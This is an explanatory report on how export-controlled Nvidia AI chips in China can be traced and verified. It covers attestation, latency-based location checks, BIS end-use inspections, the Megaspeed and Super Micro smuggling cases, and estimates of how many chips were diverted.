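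An internet address mainly shows which network a machine is on. Carriers hold large blocks of addresses and assign them to customers, so a China Telecom address could lead to the carrier's own cloud business, a customer's server in one of its buildings, or an unrelated company that buys its internet connection there. The Tom's Hardware headline *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* is therefore right about the network but doesn't establish who owned the chips.

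The IP address is weaker evidence of location. Lava warned that locating a machine this way "is not definitive", because a proxy, VPN or tunnel can route traffic through China while the hardware sits elsewhere. A Chinese company that rents servers in Malaysia could easily connect them to its home network through such a link. A machine in mainland China is still the simplest explanation for a Chinese address, but nobody has established where the hardware is, and the chips' export-licence status depends on that.

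| Site of the 32 B300s | Owner | Status under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Anyone | Diverted, since no licence is known |
| Malaysia, for example | A company with its headquarters in China | Diverted, unless BIS licensed the export |
| Malaysia, for example | A Malaysian company renting them to a Chinese customer | Possibly lawful, since 32 B300s come to about a seventh of the November 2026 limit |

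Lava said the finding did not establish an export violation. Nvidia could probably learn more by looking up the 32 identifiers in its own records, but it mentioned no such search in its public reply. The company did not deny the finding. Its spokesperson called the smuggling in recent court cases "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power, and concluded that smuggling is "a nonfactor". Those comments address the scale of smuggling but do not explain how these particular chips reached a Chinese network.

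The monitoring data was also unsigned, so anyone could publish a page listing chips they do not own. An operator in China seems to have little reason to advertise B300s, but a court would expect better proof of identity.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check that a chip is genuine, using a secret that Nvidia builds into it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes the main steps.

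1. Nvidia fuses a private key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate that identifies the chip as an authentic Nvidia product.
2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which links the chip to Nvidia's own root certificate, and checks the signatures.
3. The verifier asks for a report and includes a random number, so that nobody can send back an old one. The chip returns a signed report with measurements of its current state and details of its firmware and driver.
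4. The verifier compares those measurements with the values Nvidia expects.

If everything matches, the report came from a particular genuine chip running approved firmware. A false sticker or an invented monitoring page could not pass this check. The key is in the processor itself, so it should also survive a repair that moves the processor to another board and leaves it with the wrong serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen a large fleet and attestation to confirm the chips that matter.

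A smuggled B300 passes the test just as a lawful one does. The report does not include the chip's owner, location or licence, so it still has to be checked against the shipping register.

### Locating a chip by its response time

A verifier can combine attestation with a stopwatch. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

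Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a challenge to an H200 that should be in Johor, just across the border, and gets the reply after 8 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so the chip is at most 0.008 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 800 km away. The division by two accounts for the journey out and back. The actual distance is probably much shorter, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to compute its reply.

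A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, because a radio link can be faster than fibre. That raises the distance limit to 1,200 km. The island of Hainan, in China's far south, is more than 1,800 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

| Landmark | Round trip | Maximum distance at the speed of light | What follows |
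|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8 ms | 1,200 km | The chip is outside mainland China |
| Singapore | 40 ms | 6,000 km | It could be in Johor, Shenzhen or Beijing |
| Hong Kong | 2 ms | 300 km | It is almost certainly in Hong Kong, Macau or the southern mainland |

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply is almost no evidence that it is far away, because network congestion in Johor can cause the same delay as moving the chip to Beijing. The method is therefore much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding a missing one.

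Delays measured from several landmarks can narrow the area. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a rented GPU's delays against its true site and 11 decoy data centres around the world. The delays ruled out nine of the decoys but were consistent with the other two as well as the true site. One of the 169 landmarks gave a physically impossible result because someone had registered it in the wrong place, so the landmarks' positions also need checking.

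That precision is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China. It is too coarse to detect a transfer within a country, because a millisecond corresponds to 100 km or more and a licensed H200 could move from one Beijing company to another without any measurable change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip could give high precision, which in practice would mean a trusted server in or beside the licensee's building. The same paper suggests limiting what the operator discloses by having the device work out its own position and reveal only whether it is in a permitted area.

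The check also works only if the reply comes from the right chip. If someone moves the chip and leaves behind a substitute that can produce its signatures, the reply will still arrive on time from the old address. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical possession of the chip.

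Their alternative relies on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Each chip runs a small program in which its many processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they do so varies from chip to chip. The verifier chooses a starting value that changes the race each time, so the operator cannot reuse an old answer. By contrast, the traces that Will DePue found in published models identify a generation of chips, not an individual chip.

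Tee and Happel ran the program 480 times on 24 rented H200s. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. This is promising, but the test covered very few chips, and they have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up or move. The verifier must also record each chip's fingerprints in advance, ideally before the chip is sold.

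Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the fingerprint could identify a chip quite well and still be too slow to locate it. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of 1% would be 29 milliseconds. In fibre, that corresponds to an uncertainty of 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate response-time checks as highly effective. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, which is very little for Nvidia, and report a rudimentary prototype on H100s. They also accept that a determined operator could interfere with the network path or compromise a landmark. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is more cautious and treats network measurements as a supplement to other evidence. None of these checks works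 on a chip in a crate, so they would produce no reading for a server diverted between the factory and its first installation.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, which it described as opt-in and customer-installed. Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in 2026. A small program on each server sends readings to an online dashboard. Nvidia publishes the program's source code for customers to inspect and says the program cannot change a chip's settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia therefore could not use it to switch off smuggled chips.

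Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia planned to estimate the location of its chips, starting with Blackwell, from response times to its own servers. These estimates are only approximate, according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026). The dashboard also sorts machines into "compute zones", but customers create and assign these themselves, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. A zone named "Johor" therefore shows only where the customer says the machines are.

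The software matters less for China than the publicity suggests. It offers attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips such as the H800, H20 and H200, and it does not support the older A100 and A800. Those five models make up nearly all the Nvidia data-centre hardware that Chinese cloud companies could have obtained lawfully.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, far fewer than the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted as shipped in China in half a year. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's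 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025, as Nvidia was preparing to resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China raised alleged security flaws in the chip with the company. The regulator suspected that the H20 contained technology that could track its location and shut it down remotely, according to the Russian technology site CNews, and said it would treat any such back door as a threat to national security. It cited calls in the US Congress for compulsory tracking, including the Chip Security Act.

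A week later, an outlet tied to the regulator published a technical analysis warning of surveillance, data theft and interference with AI development (MLex, 2025). The analysis called for stronger reviews of imported chips to detect back doors and firmware weaknesses.

CNews describes no test that found a back door. That December, Nvidia said its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The American smuggling cases are at least consistent with the denial, since investigators who could secretly locate chips would have had less need to reconstruct the chips' routes from old invoices.

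A location check is not a kill switch, and a program that the owner installs and can inspect is hardly a back door. The regulator had a stronger case about the future, because firmware that US law required and a Chinese owner could not remove would be much closer to what it described.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight US lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. It would require makers of advanced AI chips to build location verification into the chips before exporting them (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

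The bill asks for "feasible and appropriate" techniques and does not prescribe one. The options include inspections, location signals and company attestations (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). A company attestation is an assurance from the company, not a cryptographic attestation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says periodic on-site audits could be used for chips that are not connected to the internet.

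An early draft prohibited features that would weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process, and left more intrusive measures to a later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Those limits address part of the Chinese complaint, though Beijing has little reason to rely on them.

Opponents doubt that the technology is ready. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued that the proposal was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

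Timing a networked chip's reply is clearly feasible, and Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use software that reports location. But the method has not been tested across hundreds of thousands of chips with some owners trying to defeat it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not passed the package as of 5 December, but it probably will, since it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

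### Chips already in China

A law about future exports would do little to help trace the chips that Chinese cloud companies already have. US rules place no general duty on the owner of a 2021 A100 or a 2023 H800 to report where the chip is. BIS could write such a duty into a new licence, but it has no licence to amend for existing chips, and the holder of a smuggled H100 will not report its location voluntarily.

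Older chips would also need new firmware, which the operator has to install. General Prohibition Ten covers this kind of servicing, so Nvidia would probably need BIS's permission to update the chips that investigators most want to find.

Many operators keep AI clusters off the public internet for ordinary security reasons, so a landmark cannot reach the machines to time their replies. According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), the Fleet Intelligence program can save its readings on the machine, but a saved file cannot be used to time a reply. Beijing would have to consent to any landmark inside China and to American auditors. After the H20 dispute, a cloud company that voluntarily installed US location software would take a considerable risk with its own regulator.

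Missing telemetry from a chip in China is therefore poor evidence of anything, but in a third country it can be useful. If Fleet Intelligence had been monitoring the GB300 rack that Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia while it was there, the rack's disappearance from the dashboard would have been a reason to visit the customer, although it would not have indicated that the rack was in Shanghai.

An outsider who rents time on a Chinese cloud can usually read the chip's model name, although the provider may hide its serial number. They may also be able to estimate the machine's location by timing replies from servers at known locations abroad. Finding a B300 in mainland China would be strong evidence of diversion, but finding an A100 there would leave its export status unresolved.

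## Inspections, supplier audits and investigations

BIS can also send someone to check where a chip is. It makes some of these visits, called end-use checks, before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, but nearly all take place after delivery. In the fiscal year to September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them on goods that had already shipped, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

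### How a check works

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. The audit covers exports to Russia and Belarus, but the steps are the same for China.

1. A BIS specialist searches shipping and licensing records for risky sales and chooses which to check.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government or the company and arranges a date.
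3. An export control officer, usually one posted to a US embassy, visits the buyer, tries to account for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.
5. The specialist takes any follow-up action that the rating requires.

| Rating | What the officer found | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The goods are there, and the buyer is using them as the licence and the rules allow | Nothing |
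| Unfavourable | Signs of a breach, such as goods in the hands of another user | An investigative lead, and a place on an internal watch list for closer screening |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for example because the company refused, could not be found or could not show what had become of the goods | The watch list, and possibly the public Unverified List |

For a licensed H200, a favourable rating is good evidence that the chip arrived and has not been moved. It is much weaker evidence about who uses the chip remotely, because an officer inspecting a server hall cannot see who is logged in.

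The file supporting a rating can also be incomplete. In 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, BIS's case system lacked shipping records or other evidence from the visit. For seven checks, the specialists could not find any supporting documents, including the officer's report. Anyone relying on a past check to show that a chip is lawful should find out whether the file lists serial numbers.

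Older chips are less likely to be chosen. One specialist told the auditors about searching sales from the previous 12 months, and another went back five years. By December 2026, an H800 delivered in summer 2023 would fall outside the shorter period, and an A100 from early 2021 would fall outside both.

Many chips also never pass through the United States. A server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia needs no US export filing, so a search of US export records would miss it. Licensed H200s are easier to select because the January 2026 policy requires them to pass through the United States.

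### Checks in China

American officers have no legal powers in mainland China. Under a 2004 arrangement, BIS sends its requests for checks to the Chinese commerce ministry, which sets up the visit with the company and sends its own officials along. The ministry can therefore block a check by not answering, and the company always knows that inspectors are coming.

In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on the Unverified List, and that after another 60 days it would start moving the company to the Entity List. Checks in China and Hong Kong combined rose sharply in the fiscal year that began that month, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions probably helped too.

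| Fiscal year | Post-shipment checks selected | US exports to China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million |

That is one check for roughly every 14,600 exports. BIS fairly objected to this kind of comparison in the Russia audit, because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless, such as farm goods. The share of AI chip shipments that BIS checked would be more useful, but the audit does not give it.

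Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's system months or years later, and for 23 of those nobody had made the visit. The auditors redacted what the goods were at BIS's request, but the exports behind those 23 checks were worth only $1.75 million in total. That would buy about 65 H200s at $27,000 each, so the exports cannot have included many AI chips. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor.

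BIS disputed the conclusion that it had not taken adequate action on China, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. It accepted the auditors' two recommendations and blamed the weaknesses on the previous administration.

### Who does the checks, and what follows a refusal

BIS told the auditors that it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations abroad in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Two agents based in the United States travelled to places the officers did not cover. A bill reproduced on congress.wiki also gives 11 officers for 2025. Officers made about 88% of that year's checks, so each would have averaged nearly 150, or almost three a week, while covering several countries.

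The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been asking for more staff. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), it requested $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, partly for enforcement abroad. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2026 that the government was stepping up efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government. The GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

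A company that turns an officer away gets an "unverified" rating. If BIS then adds it to the Unverified List, exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it, and they must get a signed statement from the company before sending it goods that need no licence. A cloud company with legacy H800s could no longer receive replacement parts under a licence exception. Its existing chips would not become unlawful, but BIS would be unlikely to license new ones.

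BIS has not always put companies on its watch list when it should have. It left off 15 companies from the 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus, and took almost two years to add another. It also left off the companies in 13 unsatisfactory checks in China and Hong Kong until the auditors raised the matter. A company's absence from these lists is therefore weak evidence that it has passed a check.

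A refusal is also weak evidence of diversion when the decision was up to the ministry. According to the bill on congress.wiki, an inconclusive check can put people on a watch list by mistake. Without other evidence, the chips' status should remain unresolved.

### What suppliers ask, and the red flags

Suppliers sell far more chips than BIS can inspect, so they have to do most of the checking themselves. Under the headquarters rule, they must check a buyer's ultimate parent as well as the destination, as the National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains. They normally also ask for a signed statement naming the end user and the end use. Sales of H200s to China and sales to foreign data centres also require the information about remote users and customer checks described earlier.

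The general red flags that BIS lists in the EAR include a buyer who knows little about the product, turns down the usual installation or maintenance, offers cash for very expensive goods, or gives a freight company as the final destination. The agency's May 2025 guidance on AI chips adds others, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run what it has ordered.

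The power test is especially useful because its result is hard to dispute. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need about 10 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's only building has a 4-megawatt supply, most of the servers must be going somewhere else or into storage.

In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed companies, and made a significant minority stake a red flag (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*). It then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS approved the first H200 licences during the suspension, so an exporter dealing with New Matrix at that time would not have had to treat a possible stake held by Wise Road, which is on the Entity List, as a red flag under that rule.

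### The limits of a signed promise

A supplier usually has no independent way to confirm what a buyer declares it will do. Even an honest declaration can go out of date when the buyer finds a new customer.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over declarations of this kind. Two allegedly told a server supplier that the goods would go only to authorised end users, and the third allegedly named a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers, which the authorities believed contained restricted Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

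The declarations commit the buyer to a version of events, so a false declaration can support a fraud charge. They also help an honest supplier show what it knew, but they are much less useful for finding a server.

Suppliers that fail to check properly can face large fines. In February 2026 BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials about $252 million, twice the value of machines it had shipped through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The settlement also requires repeated audits of its export compliance. BIS fined Bosch half the value of its unlicensed shipments to Huawei, which Bosch had reported itself.

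### Nvidia's 51% rule

Nvidia reportedly demanded that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, which went beyond checking individual orders. Udinmwen reported this on 7 November 2026, nine days before BIS released its rule on remote access, and quoted a complaint that the demand would "definitely hurt business".

The demand makes it harder to run a data centre abroad mainly for Chinese customers, but it still allows them to rent many chips there. If all its customers paid the same rate, an operator with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and earn 51% of its revenue from other customers. Those 4,900 chips have about 6.5 times the computing power that BIS now allows without a licence. A company with a large web-hosting business in Japan could rent all its AI chips to a single Chinese tenant and meet the demand.

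Honest companies may also fail the test. A small operator that earned most of its revenue from Chinese customers using 200 H200s would be well within BIS's limit but would still fail Nvidia's test.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, and became a separate cloud company in Singapore. It soon committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. US officials noticed that it had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. Megaspeed could have had an innocent reason, such as storing servers while it finished a building, but the power test should catch this kind of mismatch.

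The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

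Press reports made the investigation public in October 2025, and Senator Cotton's office (2025) released a letter asking the Commerce Secretary about the case. In December Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites repeatedly, found "no evidence of diversion" and confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". It did not mention that it had stopped selling to the company six months earlier. A supplier can cut off a customer as a precaution without evidence of diversion, but Nvidia's statement was more reassuring than its conduct.

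Official action came quickly in November 2026. Reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, who is not related to him, drew attention to the case. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not blacklisted Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

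On 16 November the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of a continuing investigation. The Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* quotes them promising to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but they announced no charges. A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Goods already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

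The scandal probably explains why the listing came that week, but not why it took 17 months after the end-use check. These were the department's first additions to the list since October 2025, so other companies had been waiting too. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation.

The listing has a fairly narrow practical effect because Megaspeed already needed a licence for new advanced chips under the rule of 19 November. According to Tom's Hardware, the listing adds a presumption of denial.

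Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Singapore is still trying to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government had asked Washington for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming" (The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

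The agencies have not said what the June 2025 check found, and they have not identified any diverted chips. No one has shown that Megaspeed was the unnamed Malaysian customer for the rack traced to Shanghai. The status of a chip known only to have been sold to Megaspeed is therefore unresolved.

### The Super Micro case

The largest US prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, along with a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker. The three allegedly used a Southeast Asian company as the buyer on paper for servers meant for customers in China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

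Each man faces charges of conspiring to violate export law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export charge carries up to 20 years in prison. When the department announced the case, Liaw and the broker were under arrest and the manager was a fugitive. All three are presumed innocent. Super Micro's independent directors have hired a law firm for their own inquiry, and the firm has brought in forensic accountants, according to Fortune (2026).

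The Justice Department alleges that the Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that many of them went to China. BIS's annual report instead describes a conspiracy to export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The department gives a value for the servers sent to China in only one period, alleging that at least $510 million worth went there from late April to mid-May 2025. At $450,000 each, the highest price in the Shanghai loan filings, that would be more than 1,100 servers. The department does not give the number of servers or the GPU model, so any count of chips from this case is a guess.

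The case also damages confidence in audits. Prosecutors allege that the stock shown to Super Micro's compliance team in August 2025 was not what the company had shipped, and that the real servers had already gone to China. They say the defendants prepared for a later Commerce Department inspection in the same way, but do not say whether this deceived the inspectors.

No public evidence suggests that Nvidia's inspectors were deceived at Megaspeed. But a supplier's statement that it visited and saw the chips is weak evidence unless the supplier also explains how it identified them. Counting servers is no substitute for matching the serial numbers of running chips. An operator who cannot run the machines for an inspector should have to explain why.

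### Why court cases rarely lead to a rack

The Commerce and Justice departments say 17 people face charges in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. These cases are among the best sources on how chips leave the legal supply chain, because investigators can obtain company emails, invoices and private messages that journalists usually cannot.

Prosecutions are much less informative about where the chips are now. To convict someone of conspiring to break export law, prosecutors must prove an agreement, the defendant's intent and, in practice, that the goods were meant for a place that required a licence, but they do not have to find the data centre. The buyers and their machines are usually in China, where US agents cannot search a building or compel a witness.

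According to the Justice Department, the Super Micro defendants discussed in messages where in China the servers would go, so investigators may know some of the destinations. The department has not named those destinations, and a delivery address could belong to a dealer or a warehouse.

Singapore's fraud case covers even less of the supply chain, because a false statement to a supplier is enough for fraud wherever the servers end up. Investigators traced the servers to Malaysia, and in March 2025 the law minister, K Shanmugam, said Singapore did not know whether they had gone any further. Malaysia would have to supply that information.

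BIS cases generally take four or five years from opening to closure, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. At that pace, the Megaspeed investigation would end in 2028 or 2029, when many of the chips will be near the end of their useful lives.

A court case would be most useful for tracing chips if it made the serial numbers of the diverted servers public. An assessor could then compare those numbers with an operator's inventory or a Chinese loan filing, and a match would settle that server's export-licence status even if its route was unknown.

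## Estimating how much of the national stock is lawful

Nobody has published serial numbers for more than a small fraction of the AI chips in China. Analysts who want a national figure have to build it from sales data, court cases and press reports, using a simple balance:

Chips in China = legacy deliveries + licensed deliveries + diverted chips − retired chips

They estimate each term by model and year, add the accelerators that China makes itself, and compare the total with the computing capacity that researchers have observed or the Chinese government claims. The lawful part of this total is the chips that entered China lawfully. Some will since have lost that status because an owner resold them without a licence, but nobody can count those sales.

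### Lawful deliveries

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its sales figures come mostly from the research group Epoch AI, which works them out from financial reports and company disclosures (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025).

The models differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" (H100e) by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by an H100's. For Nvidia's models in the table, dividing the total processing performance (TPP) figures gives the same result. An H20 counts as 2,368 ÷ 15,832 = 0.15 of an H100.

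| Model | Lawful deliveries | H100e per chip | H100e in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD's MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 0.62 | 22,000 |
| All | 1,966,000 | 0.24 | 463,000 |

The AMD figure is probably too high. ChinaTalk counts each MI308X as about two-thirds of an H100. That would give the chip a TPP of at least 10,000, more than twice the level at which every data-centre chip has needed a licence since 2023. AMD designed the MI308X to stay under the limits, so 32,500 of them are very unlikely to total more than 5,000 H100e. Correcting this lowers the total by less than 4%.

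ChinaTalk gives a range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, mainly because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide and outsiders have to guess how many went to China. The H20 is easier to count because Nvidia made it for the Chinese market.

Nvidia's reported revenue from China is a poor guide to the lawful stock on its own, because the company has sorted sales by the customer's billing address. In its fiscal year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but goods shipped there made up less than 2%. The $17 billion Nvidia attributed to China and Hong Kong that year also includes gaming cards and network equipment. That sum would buy 1.4 million H20s at $12,000 each, whereas Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates of roughly one million lawful Nvidia deliveries in 2024.

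The assumed price per chip matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, which is 1.5 million chips at $12,000, but 1.8 million at $10,000 or 1.3 million at $14,000. Large buyers negotiate their own prices, and Nvidia doesn't publish them.

Reported orders are a worse basis for an estimate because they can far exceed deliveries. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress counted about 1 million H20s in China and another 1.3 million on order. Together that makes 2.3 million, about 50% more than ChinaTalk's count of what arrived. The gap is larger for the H200. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), but Nvidia appears to have delivered no more than about 120,000 under licence by late October.

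Analysts sometimes use Nvidia's H20 write-down as a cross-check. In the quarter to April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. Analysts subtract these chips from the orders because China did not receive them. Accountants value stock at cost, so dividing the charge by the selling price underestimates the number of chips. Some of the charge was also for parts that Nvidia had not yet made into chips.

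ChinaTalk subtracts nothing for chips that have burnt out. If 5% of A100s failed beyond repair each year, a batch from 2021 would have lost about 23% by the end of 2026. This would have little effect on the lawful total, because A100s make up only 13% of the lawful processing power. Old chips also stay in use. Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that much of the A100's six-year-old generation was "sold out in the cloud". Since the legacy stock is older than the smuggled stock, ignoring retirements slightly overstates the lawful share.

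### Estimates of diverted chips

Three organisations have published estimates with a stated method.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Period | 2024 only | 2024 and 2025 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Method | Dealers multiplied by sales per dealer | The CNAS figure for 2024, plus a simulation for 2025 | Average of a dealer model and a model built on known cases |
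| Central estimate, chips | 140,000 | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| Central estimate, H100e | 103,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range, H100e | 13,000 to 599,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), bases its estimate on smuggling reports from six news outlets and describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases. The estimate is a number of chips, which Epoch AI later converted into H100 equivalents (H100e).

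ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s. Its cumulative total is therefore about 37,000 H100e too high. A bigger problem is that a single case can change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its central figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

Epoch AI's case-based model starts from a list of about 157,000 chips drawn from indictments and investigative reports. Two entries, Super Micro with about 80,000 chips and Megaspeed with 50,000, account for 89% of the list's processing power.

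The Megaspeed entry is based on the gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 were not necessarily diverted, so Epoch AI's estimate for this case ranges down to zero. The Super Micro entry is firmer because it rests on an indictment and a broker in the case has since pleaded guilty, according to The Vanguard USA.

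Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It uses a central estimate of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators know of 100,000 diverted chips, a 10% detection rate implies a total of 1 million, while an 80% rate implies 125,000. No public evidence shows which rate is closer to the truth.

The other half of the estimate uses CNAS's method of multiplying the number of Chinese dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). The case-based model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the dealer model gives 700,000. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two, which narrows the range. This is justified if the two models' errors are unrelated, but both rely on some of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

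The three estimates are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI says CNAS strongly inspired its dealer model, so the estimates' rough agreement is only limited evidence for any of them.

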